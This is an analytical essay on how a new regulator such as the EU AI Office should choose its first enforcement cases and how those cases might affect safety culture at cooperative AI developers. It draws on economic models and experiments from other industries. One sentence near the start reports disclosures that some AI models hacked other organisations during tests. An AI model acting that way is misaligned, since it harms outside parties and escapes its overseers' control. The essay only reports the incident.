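# Does Early Enforcement Against the Worst Offenders Improve Safety Culture at Careful AI Developers?

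## The question and the ideas behind it

Regulatory enforcement is how a public authority gets firms to obey the law. The authority can ask for documents, inspect, warn, fine and, as a last resort, close a business. A new authority has staff for only a handful of cases and has to choose them from among different kinds of firms. Flagrant offenders break the rules openly, seriously or repeatedly, so a regulator can prove the breach with little work. Non-responders ignore the regulator's letters or never file what the law plainly requires. Other firms reply on time, publish their safety procedures and attend meetings, but may still have internal problems that are very hard to see from outside.

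New regulators usually open their first cases against firms that openly break the rules and firms that stay silent. This is understandable, since the evidence is at hand and losing a first case would be embarrassing. The effect of these cases on safety at careful developers is much less clear. A careful developer here means an AI developer that has published safety procedures and cooperates with regulators, though it may not comply with every rule. A fine on a rival might push such a company to examine its own work more closely. It might also change nothing, or leave its managers self-satisfied.

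The European Union now faces this choice. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Nobody has yet measured how enforcement affects safety culture at AI developers, so most of the evidence must come from other industries.

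### Responsive regulation

Most regulators long believed that patient persuasion gets firms to comply, while most academics who studied them believed that only tough sanctions work. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that a regulator start with persuasion, get tougher only when a firm fails to cooperate, and ease off once the firm starts cooperating.

They draw the possible responses as an enforcement pyramid, with each layer sized by its share of enforcement activity. In their main example, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. Next it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and at the top of the pyramid it revokes the licence permanently.

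The exact steps vary by industry, but having several matters because a regulator with one enormous sanction often cannot use it. If an agency's only serious sanction is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever do so, and the station's managers know this. Intermediate steps let the regulator respond somewhat more harshly to each further refusal. They also discourage stalling, since a firm that drags out negotiations moves up the pyramid to harsher sanctions in the meantime.

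The logic behind the climb is tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if neither cheats. The firm wants low regulatory costs and the regulator wants compliance. Under tit-for-tat the regulator begins by cooperating and then copies the firm's last move, so it punishes a firm that cheated and forgives it as soon as it complies again.

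This can work when a firm deals with the regulator repeatedly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with honest cooperation, a firm gains 10 whenever it cheats a friendly regulator and loses 4 whenever it cheats a punitive one. A firm that always cheats gains 10 in the first round and loses 4 in each later round, so by the fourth round it is behind. In a one-off encounter it would keep the 10, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a pure profit-seeker in that case.

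Suppose that the regulator notices the cheating in only a fraction *q* of rounds and stays friendly after the others. In each later round the firm expects 10(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 10/14, or about 71 percent. So tit-for-tat needs a regulator who can see what the firm did. The regulator can easily see an open breach but may miss a flaw in how a laboratory runs its internal tests. The laboratory's managers may well be unaware of the flaw too, in which case they have not made a decision to cheat that a threat could change.

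Ayres and Braithwaite give several reasons to stay at the base of the pyramid with firms that cooperate. Punishment is expensive, and a mine inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also spoils good will. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite quite often met managers who did costly things for their residents even though they faced almost no legal risk if they didn't, and such people are insulted when an inspector treats them as cheats. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Safety directors at coal mines would take the inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show where the files were, though they would have less reason to do so if the agency never punished anybody. Finally, regulators have to rely on persuasion where technology changes faster than officials can write rules, and this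 is about as true of AI as of any industry.

Enforcement against the worst offenders can still affect how other firms behave. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply, provided that the threat against the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These percentages are one official's impressions of wartime shops and manufacturers, and they should not be applied to AI. But the idea behind them is the best reason for a regulator to start with flagrant offenders, because on this account the main purpose of acting against them is to get the 75 percent to comply.

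It is harder to say how well the whole arrangement works. When Braithwaite and colleagues classified ninety-six Australian agencies, they found a cluster that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. This shows that regulators can operate while keeping their strongest powers in reserve, but not whether the firms under them behaved any better. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation is more likely to get the intended reaction where the regulator has the standing to bring law and morality into line in the eyes of the firms.

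*Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory on Braithwaite's website, adds a pyramid of supports to the pyramid of sanctions. The regulator looks for strengths and builds on them, so that industry leaders raise their own standards and then pull the laggards up. On that view, it could make sense for a small agency to use its scarce staff on the best firms from the beginning.

### Two kinds of deterrence

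Specific deterrence is a penalty's effect on the punished firm, such as when a fined developer rebuilds its testing procedures. General deterrence is the effect on other firms, such as when a competitor reads about the fine and rebuilds its own. Specific deterrence seems to occur in at least one field. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, which presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses subject to the US Clean Water Act, found that a firm's own experience of penalties and its corporate culture both mattered for compliance. But a careful developer watching a rival's case can respond only to general deterrence.

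Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, use the term "signal case" for a severe, publicised penalty against one firm that others in the industry may hear of. In the standard theory, managers who hear of it raise their estimate of the risk and spend more on compliance. Thornton and colleagues also describe a vaguer mechanism, which they call implicit general deterrence. Many managers simply assume that rules carry penalties, much as a driver in an unfamiliar city obeys speed limits without asking whom the police have stopped recently. If the people who run careful AI developers make the same assumption, a first case against another developer may add very little, because they were already behaving as though enforcement existed.

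### Safety culture and written rules

Deterrence theory mostly concerns compliance, but the public needs more than compliance from a company that handles something dangerous. The nuclear industry learned this from the Chernobyl accident. The phrase "safety culture" first appeared in a 1986 report on the accident by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it became popular before people had agreed on what it meant.

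The same group expanded on the idea in a 1988 report, and the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) formally defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general, not just at nuclear plants. In plainer words, safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when no rule or inspector is forcing it.

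The 1991 report states that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It calls for staff to have a questioning attitude. Before a task that affects safety, workers should ask whether they understand it, whether anything about the circumstances is unusual, what could go wrong, and what would follow if it did. A worker who follows the procedure exactly but asks none of these questions complies with the rules but contributes little to safety. IAEA (2002) states that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential, and that winning the workforce's commitment is equally important.

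The same distinction applies to AI developers. A developer could file every document on time and still employ engineers who ignore a strange entry in a test log because a launch is close. That would be box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a rule without serving its purpose. A team with excellent habits could also miss a filing deadline.

Attitudes are hard to observe, so the IAEA group looked for outward signs of them, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker way exists, stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and report errors that had no apparent consequences. Hardly any of this shows up in the paperwork a company sends to a regulator. The group accepted that managers must discipline staff for gross negligence or repeated failings, but warned against doing so in a way that encourages people to conceal their errors. The warning concerns managers and staff,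 but the same danger plausibly exists between a regulator and a firm, since a developer that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer.

### Four possible effects on a careful firm

In the textbook account, a signal case works by threat. Managers hear that another company was penalized, conclude that the regulator might penalize theirs too, and spend more on compliance.

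Thornton and colleagues describe two gentler effects of penalties, reminder and reassurance. In a large company, a sincere commitment at head office does not always reach the person doing the work, and news of a penalty elsewhere can prompt managers to check. The news can also reassure a firm that pays for compliance that its competitors do not gain by skipping it, which is Bowles's argument from the point of view of a firm in the 75 percent. Reassurance can keep a careful firm careful, which is valuable where competition is fierce, but only the reminder gives anyone a reason to look for unnoticed failures.

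The last effect is harmful and takes two forms, neglect and complacency. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that punitive enforcement can decay into a legalism that concentrates on "specific, simple, visible violations" and neglects the systemic problems underneath. This neglect starts with the regulator, though firms may well follow the regulator's attention to whatever is easiest to prove. Complacency arises inside the firm. Thornton and colleagues point out that managers may think their own company too different from the punished one to face a higher risk. They may then conclude that their own safety culture is fine, though this is conjecture. The IAEA group expected a similar reaction in 1991, when it predicted that everyone shown a description of a good safety culture would answer, "But this is what we do already".

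Several of these effects could occur in one company at once. After a rival is fined, a developer's lawyers might recheck every filing, while its head of research concludes that the regulator is busy with a worse offender.

### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

The AI Office has sole authority over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). National authorities handle most of the other rules. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. Providers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

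Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists the Office's powers in the order it would normally use them. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code. When it finds a breach or a serious risk of large-scale harm, it can require the provider to take corrective measures, and in extreme cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Office can back these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros.

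This looks much like an enforcement pyramid. The base is what the Office calls technical compliance dialogues, which WSGR Data Advisor reports are its preferred first tool. The Office keeps its formal powers in reserve for concerns that the dialogues do not resolve. Companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code through which providers can show that they comply, can expect more trust, and Christoph notes that the others can expect more requests for information. Failing to answer a request can itself lead to a fine, so a company that does not respond gives the Office a case that is easy to prove.

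The sanctions at the top of the pyramid may be harder to use than they look. Withdrawing a leading model would hurt the European businesses that depend on it, and could turn out to be the same kind of sanction as in the television-station example. Regulators can at least set fines at any amount below the cap. There is also a gap lower down, at the testing stage, where outsiders see very little. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

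Staffing is the tighter limit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary reply in which the responsible commissioner said the Office employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people, and ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

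A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even so, The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, so a developer's published procedures don't guarantee that the Office can easily examine its models. The Commission also opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. For failures that don't appear in the filings, this tool may matter as much as extra inspectors, because it lets an engineer at a careful developer speak to the regulator privately, as the coal-mine safety directors did when they took the inspector aside.

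## What theories of enforcement predict for firms that are not the target

The AI Office has the staff for only a few cases at a time. How those cases affect a careful developer depends on how its managers make decisions, and theorists make very different assumptions about this. Some assume that managers closely track the odds of being penalized. Others assume that managers are decent people who follow a costly rule as long as their competitors do, or who break rules without noticing.

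### Firms that are good only if others are

Bowles thought that most firms obey a rule only as long as the government punishes the few that evade it, and officials at other agencies often make the same argument. Thornton and colleagues, drawing on work by Bardach and Kagan, describe it as the idea that penalties for the "bad apples" help keep the "contingently good apples" good.

A careful firm may stop following a safety rule when its rivals break it, either because its managers fear losing customers to a rival that skips an expensive test and releases its model a month earlier, or because they resent being the only ones who comply. A small fine could satisfy managers who mainly want someone to call out the cheating, but it won't help a firm that is losing customers, because the rival can pay the fine and keep the advantage of releasing early. So if commercial pressure makes careful developers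 cut back on safety, the first penalties have to be large enough to take away the rival's gain.

Compliance may also spread by example. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, cites John Scholz's argument that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. If so, an agency may do better with short bursts of very intensive enforcement than with a steady programme, which is another argument for a new regulator to make a strong start.

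Contingent compliance is probably more fragile among AI developers than among wartime shopkeepers, because there are far fewer developers. Suppose each contingent firm complies only if it expects at least 80 percent of the others to comply. Then 95 percent of the industry complies if the contingent firms trust each other, but if they don't, compliance falls to Bowles's 20 percent, the firms that would comply with any rule, and stays there. The 5 percent who evade are too few to cause this collapse unless their success convinces the contingent firms that others won't comply. In an industry with only a handful of leading developers, though, a single evader could be a fifth of the firms and hold an even larger share of the market.

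The argument's weak point is that a contingent firm has to know what the others are doing. A developer can easily find out that a rival published no safety framework, but it can hardly know whether the rival's engineers investigate strange test results, so it can't make its own diligence depend on theirs. The survey by Thornton and colleagues found that news of penalties does reassure firms, but a company reassured about its rivals' filings still knows very little about how they run their tests.

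### One case for ten firms

Standard economic models of crime assume that potential offenders already know the odds of punishment, so seeing someone else punished does not affect what they do next. Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart make this point in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, and change the assumption so that people estimate the odds partly from experience. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, two crime policy researchers, offer a different model in their 2009 paper "The Dynamics of Deterrence". In their model, dealing with one offender changes the real odds for everyone else, because it frees the enforcer to turn to the next.

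In a hypothetical example, ten firms can each gain 3 by taking the same shortcut. The penalty is 10, and the regulator has the staff to bring only one case a year. If all ten take the shortcut and the regulator picks one at random, each firm has a one in ten chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1. The gain of 3 is larger, so all ten keep taking the shortcut even though the regulator punishes one of them every year.

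The same ten firms could also all comply. A firm that cut the corner alone would lose 10 for certain. If two firms cut it, each expects to lose 5, and if three do, about 3.3, which is still more than the gain. With four offenders, the expected loss drops to 2.5, which is less than the gain. So a firm will cut the corner if it expects at least three others to do so, and will otherwise comply. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

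The regulator can get from the bad state to the good one without hiring anyone. It numbers the firms from one to ten and announces that it will bring its single case against the lowest-numbered firm that cuts the corner. Firm 1 would now face a certain loss of 10 for a gain of 3 if it cut the corner, so it complies. Firm 2 can work this out and knows that the case would fall on it if it cut the corner, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each firm down to Firm 10, so all ten comply and the regulator never has to punish anyone.

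Kleiman's own version, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), has two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. Once the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first if both violate, Al complies. Bob would then certainly be penalized for violating, so he complies too. Kleiman adds that where violations are already common, the enforcer can concentrate on a few offenders until they comply, then use the freed capacity to target more.

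*On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (2024) shows a related result in a different field. A lobby that wants to stop policymakers from supporting a policy needs only enough money to punish one of them. It threatens to punish them in the order in which they speak up, so nobody wants to speak first. But the lobby has to observe the order perfectly, announce its strategy publicly and commit to it.

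Starting with the worst offender is a kind of priority order, but unlike a numbered list, it lets a firm change its place by behaving better. This gives every firm some reason to improve. The economists James Andreoni and Laura Gee tested a rule of this type in the laboratory. The ranking fails if all the firms are equally bad. If ten firms have skipped the same precaution, the regulator is in effect choosing at random again, and a firm that reforms gives up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1. The regulator then needs a tie-breaker, such as size or the date of the breach, and has to announce that too.

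### What has to be true for the threat to move on

The argument works only if the regulator can see the violations and rank them, as in Kleiman's real examples. One is a programme for people on probation, and the approach he recommends for drug users on probation relies on regular testing, which gives quick and cheap evidence. An unfiled safety report is about as easy to detect as a failed drug test, but a team's habit of explaining away odd results is harder to detect. If the regulator can rank only the visible failings, the threat of enforcement moves from firm to firm until they have all filed their reports, then stops without ever having applied to the hidden failings.

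Firms can also affect how much the regulator sees. Heyes describes models in which companies invest in what he calls "uninspectability". A polluter might set up clean dummy areas in its plant so that an inspector's samples are less likely to come from the illegal outlet, or buy more land to keep remote sensors at a distance. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections push firms towards technology that is harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections have the opposite effect. An agency that accepts this model should therefore inspect less often but more thoroughly. AI developers might similarly make a habit of keeping worrying results out of written records, though this is speculation.

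Kleiman also stresses that a threat deters offenders only if they perceive it, and he warns against assuming that they will notice even large changes in their risk. A regulator that privately intends to go after the worst firm next deters no one. A new authority should therefore publish its order of priority before it opens cases. Publishing the penalty afterwards is a weaker signal, because other firms have to guess why the regulator chose that target.

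The other requirement is that the first target gives way. If Firm 1 in the example gained 12 from cutting the corner instead of 3, it would cut the corner every year, pay the penalty of 10 and come out 2 ahead. The regulator would use its one case on Firm 1 every year, and the other nine firms would face no risk. They would be freer to cheat than under the random draw, where cheating carried an expected penalty of 1. A second case per year would fix the problem, since it would fall on Firm 2 and restart the chain. Each defiant firm therefore uses up one case each year it holds out.

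Some firms can defy a regulator and lose little. A company with few assets can't pay a large fine, and Heyes cites evidence that American corporations put their riskiest activities into such subsidiaries for this reason. A small firm outside Europe that doesn't respond to the regulator could be in much the same position. Wealthy firms can hold out by going to court. William Reilly, as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that companies challenged four out of every five of his decisions in court. A regulator could escalate penalties until the firm is better off complying, as the enforcement pyramid recommends, or assign separate staff to a stubborn firm so that their colleagues can move on to other work. Both are easier for a large agency than for a small one.

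The benefit of concentrating enforcement also depends on how common violations were to begin with. Osofsky's *Concentrated Enforcement in a Best-Case Tax Enforcement Regime* extends the case for concentration from crime to taxation, but only for sectors where compliance is low. In the ten-firm example, if only two firms are cutting the corner, choosing between them at random already gives each an expected penalty of 5, which is enough to stop them. An order of priority is most useful when there are so many offenders that each faces little risk of punishment. If most leading AI developers already meet the visible requirements, going after the worst offender first adds less than Kleiman and Kilmer's main result suggests.

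### Good standing and the watch list

A regulator that concentrates on bad firms has fewer inspectors for the rest. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a model in which the regulator does this deliberately. He wanted to explain why American polluters seemed to comply most of the time when the authorities hardly ever punished them. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where officials knew of 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221.

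In the model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. Firms in good standing face a low chance of inspection, *p*₁, and a low fine, *F*₁. Firms on the watch list face a higher chance, *p*₂, and a higher fine, *F*₂. When an inspector finds a violation at a firm in good standing, the firm pays the low fine and moves to the watch list. When an inspector finds a watched firm in compliance, the firm returns to good standing with probability *u*. Complying costs each firm *c* per period, and each firm values a cost next period at a fraction *β* of the same cost today.

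A firm complies all the time only if

$$c \le p_1F_1,$$

that is, if compliance costs no more than the expected fine in good standing. The watch list adds nothing to this threshold. A firm that would comply in either group pays *c* in both, so moving to the watch list costs it nothing extra.

For a firm with higher costs, the best plan is to cut corners while in good standing and comply while on the watch list. This holds when

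$$p_1F_1 < c \le p_2F_2 + \frac{\beta p_2u\,(p_2F_2-p_1F_1)}{1-\beta+\beta p_1}.$$

The first term on the right, *p*₂*F*₂, is the expected fine for violating while on the watch list. The fraction is the extra incentive to comply there, which comes from the chance of returning to good standing, where the firm can cut corners at a lower expected fine. Above this upper limit, the firm never complies.

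Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with inspection probabilities of 0.2 for firms in good standing and 0.5 for watched firms. The fines are 50 and 300 respectively, and *β* and *u* are both 0.9. The lower threshold is the expected fine in good standing, 0.2 × 50 = 10. The expected fine on the watch list is 0.5 × 300 = 150. For a firm that always violates, being in good standing is worth 140 ÷ 0.28 = 500 more than being watched. Complying once on the watch list gives the firm a discounted chance of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 of moving to good standing. That chance is worth 0.405 × 500 = 202.5, which is added to the expected fine of 150 to give an upper threshold of 352.5.

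A firm whose compliance cost is 200 would pay 200 per period if it always complied. If it never complied, it would end up on the watch list permanently and pay an average of 150. If it violates the rules until an inspector catches it, then complies until it is back in good standing, its long-run average is only about 68. It complies only while it is on the watch list, which is roughly 31 percent of the time. Cason and Gangadharan remark that the "good guys", the firms in good standing, can afford to cheat while the "bad guys" on the watch list comply.

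Suppose the regulator moves inspectors away from firms in good standing, so that their chance of inspection drops from 0.2 to 0.05. The upper threshold rises to about 562, because watched firms will pay more to regain a status that now brings fewer inspections. But the firm with a cost of 200 now spends only 10 percent of its time on the watch list, so its compliance falls from 31 to 10 percent. Concentrating inspections this way gets more compliance from firms under watch but reduces compliance across the industry.

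In an experiment, people responded less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University choose repeatedly whether to comply. With a compliance cost of 200 and the numbers above, the model predicts no compliance in good standing and full compliance on the watch list. The students complied 11 percent of the time in good standing and 63 percent on the watch list. They complied more on the watch list, as Harrington expected, but students choosing for small sums have no reputation to protect and no colleagues who would object.

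Whether careful AI developers behave like this depends on why they comply. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics explain the high compliance of American firms by social norms and corporate culture, not by Harrington's incentives. If a developer tests its models because its staff think they should, it won't stop when inspections become rarer. Heyes adds that some basic results about self-reporting no longer hold once even a modest group of firms routinely reports honestly.

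However, a firm's good standing may be very weak evidence of what it does. According to Heyes, environmental agencies usually counted a plant as compliant until they could show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by a US government auditor that only 3 percent of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually were. The figure is old and concerns smokestacks, but a new AI regulator is also likely to treat a developer as compliant simply because nobody has shown a breach.

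As a remedy, Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proposes moving firms onto the watch list at random, while still making them prove compliance to get off it. In the example above, the regulator could put a firm in good standing on the list with probability 0.2 each period and stop inspecting firms in good standing altogether. The firm would still comply 31 percent of the time, but the regulator would need about 15 inspections per hundred firm-periods instead of 29. The scheme isn't feasible when compliance is very expensive or when the regulator wants nearly full compliance, and the firm still complies only while it is on the list. Even so, occasional random in-depth inspections of firms with clean records would reach careful developers in a way that cases against flagrant offenders cannot.

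Leniency towards cooperative firms can also be part of a deal. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman explain the same puzzle by supposing that an agency tolerates violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Say that complying costs a firm 15 in each of two areas and the maximum penalty in each is 10. If the agency punishes violations in both areas, the firm complies in neither, because the penalties are cheaper. If the agency offers to ignore one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than the 20 it would pay in penalties. But the same offer reduces compliance by a firm whose costs are below 10 in each area, since that firm would have complied in both without a deal. A regulator that asks developers few questions about testing because they file paperwork promptly could make this mistake with developers that would have complied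 fully anyway.

### Effort moves to what inspectors can measure

Harrington's firm knowingly cuts a corner, but the next argument assumes only that attention is limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. In their leading example, teachers paid by test scores may work harder at the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Some go further, like the South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

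When tasks compete for the same hours, a worker puts each hour wherever it brings the most reward. If measured work earns a bonus and unmeasured work earns nothing, every hour goes to the measured work. The employer can't fix this by rewarding the unmeasured work, because it has nothing to base the reward on, so it can only make the bonus smaller.

In the two-task version of the model, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

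$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how many hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. The denominator reduces the reward when the measurement is noisy (σ₁²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*).

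The result depends mostly on the numerator. Suppose an extra hour of preparing filings is worth 4 to the public and an extra hour of safety testing is worth 6. If each hour on filings takes half an hour from testing, the numerator is 4 − 3 = 1, and the regulator should press only gently for filings. If it takes a full hour, the numerator is 4 − 6 = −2, and any pressure does more harm than good.

In a more extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may contain no incentives. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on the assumption that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner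 wishes. If there is any bonus for speed, the builder puts all of the effort into speed and the job is worthless.

The paper is about employment, so it applies to regulation only by analogy. A publicised fine for late or missing filings gives every developer that hears of it a stronger incentive to file. Careful developers are the most likely to respond, because they have compliance staff who read such news. If staff at a careful developer then spend a month improving its filings when they would otherwise have tested the next model for dangerous behaviour, safety gets worse at a firm that had done nothing wrong.

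Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis contains several ways around the problem. One is that the tasks may help each other instead of competing. If an hour on filings leads to half an hour more testing, the numerator in the example becomes 4 + 3 = 7 and strong pressure is right. This is plausible where the filing must include something substantive, such as a log of every incident, and much less plausible where it is a general description of the company's values.

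Another solution is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give strong incentives only in the first. A large developer can have lawyers prepare the filings while researchers do the tests. This protects the researchers' time, except when the lawyers need answers from them, but the two teams still compete for budget and senior managers' attention. A small developer may not have enough people to separate the jobs.

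An employer can also restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task. A regulator could likewise leave testing unscored and limit what competes with it, for example by requiring a minimum period between the end of training and release. Engineers who want to find flaws would then have time to look for them. This approach depends on engineers doing some of the testing willingly, which is reasonable to assume at a careful developer but much less reasonable at a flagrant offender.

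Fines for not answering a regulator's letters may push effort towards paperwork, but the answers also help the regulator see the rest of a firm's work. If the AI Office uses its first requests to find out how developers test their models, it could later reward good testing directly, and the shift towards paperwork would be temporary. If it only checks that replies arrived on time, the shift will continue without giving the Office this insight into developers' work.

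Harsh penalties can also discourage self-reporting. In a model by Livernois and McKenna that Heyes describes, a factory's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged, and an owner who reports this must also plug it back in. Harsh fines for the lapse stop owners from reporting, so more machines stay unplugged. The regulator does better with a mild penalty for a reported lapse and a much harsher one for concealment. For AI developers, this suggests that a first case would do more to encourage reporting if it concerned a concealed incident rather than one the company had reported itself.

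### Law for people who think they comply

All of these models assume that managers know what they are doing. But Yuval Feldman, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Good People* (2019) that good people constantly mislead themselves about their behaviour and believe they are within the law when they are not. He thinks we have the wrong picture of who the "bad guys" are, since almost all of us break laws, contracts and ethical norms in small ways. His examples include insurance fraud, theft by employees and tax evasion, much of which he describes as mindless and banal.

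Enforcement usually works by penalizing misconduct. The threat of a penalty can influence someone who is deciding whether to commit a violation, but not someone who doesn't realize they are committing one. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2022) quotes the book it covers on this problem, describing ordinary people who do wrong "without being aware of the full meaning of their behaviour".

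AI laboratories have many chances to make this type of error. Suppose an engineer finds, two days before a launch, that a model behaved strangely in one test out of two hundred. Such results usually come from a faulty test. She wants the launch to go ahead, her colleagues have worked on it for months, and she sincerely concludes that the result is noise. She would be shocked to be compared to a company that throws away regulators' letters, so news of a fine against one won't make her look at the result again. It may even strengthen her belief that safety problems happen elsewhere.

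It is unclear how far this applies to companies. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that Feldman's book does not discuss corporate law. A firm's committees, auditors and rival departments could catch one person's self-deception, but they could also share it if everyone involved wants the launch. In *Corporate Law for Good People*, Feldman, Libson and Parchomovsky (2021) extend the argument to company officers. They attribute a large share of corporate wrongdoing to "bounded ethicality", meaning limits in people's thinking and motives that lead to biased decisions that seem legitimate to the people making them. They also argue that some existing corporate governance measures may make well-meaning officers behave worse.

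A defender of deterrence can accept most of this and still support early cases against flagrant offenders. Some people do weigh the penalty before breaking a rule, and a regulator that never punished them would lose the compliance of the contingent firms as well. Feldman's stated aim is to make people more ethical, "not just more rational", which leaves room for ordinary penalties alongside other measures. His argument is a reason not to rely on the first cases to fix problems at careful firms, but a much weaker reason not to bring those cases.

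Self-deception also has limits, because it needs some ambiguity. People can more easily believe that an odd result was noise than that a report was filed when it wasn't. Many violations at firms that want to comply have a simpler cause, such as a department that misunderstood a complicated rule. A reminder can help with that, since a manager who checks will find the missed step without having to question anyone's motives.

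Much therefore depends on what a published decision contains. The engineer might reopen the test after reading how a competent team persuaded itself to dismiss a warning, but a decision that records only that a company ignored four letters gives her nothing to compare with her own work. A regulator can win a case against a flagrant offender without finding out why warnings were dismissed, and a small office has little reason to spend months investigating that.

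## Experiments on punishing the worst offender

A regulator that threatens the worst firm first expects the next-worst firm to realize that it will be next, but people may not reason that far ahead. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on paid volunteers, parents, television owners and factories, but never on AI developers. It also isn't always clear which subjects in these experiments correspond to the careful firm.

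### Avoiding last place

In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) had 192 paid volunteers play games in groups of four. Each round, every player had five tokens. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it, while a token in the common pot paid $2 to each of the four players. A selfish player keeps everything, because giving up $3 to get back $2 is a loss. If everyone does this, they each earn $16, but if they all gave everything, they would each earn $41.

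For ten rounds there was no punishment, and players gave an average of 1.56 tokens. A computer then began to fine whoever gave the least. If the lowest contribution was *g*₁ and the second-lowest was *g*₂, the fine in dollars was

$$P = 3(g_2-g_1)+3.$$

The first part takes back what the lowest contributor gains by giving less than the second-lowest. The extra $3 makes that player regret coming last. If all four players give the same amount and it is less than five tokens, each pays $3.

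Suppose the players give 1, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. The one-token player pays a fine of $9 and ends the round $3 behind the three-token player, who pays nothing. In the next round, the one-token player would do best to give four tokens. The three-token player would then be the lowest giver and have a reason to give more. The process stops only when everyone gives five.

People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Contributions jumped as soon as the fines began and averaged 4.57 tokens over the next ten rounds. Average earnings, net of fines, rose from $23.82 to $37.28 per round. In another version, groups could pay a total of $2 for this kind of policing, and they did 85 percent of the time. They contributed 4.74 tokens on average when they paid for it and 0.71 when they did not, which fits Bowles's view that most people will behave well if someone deals with the cheats.

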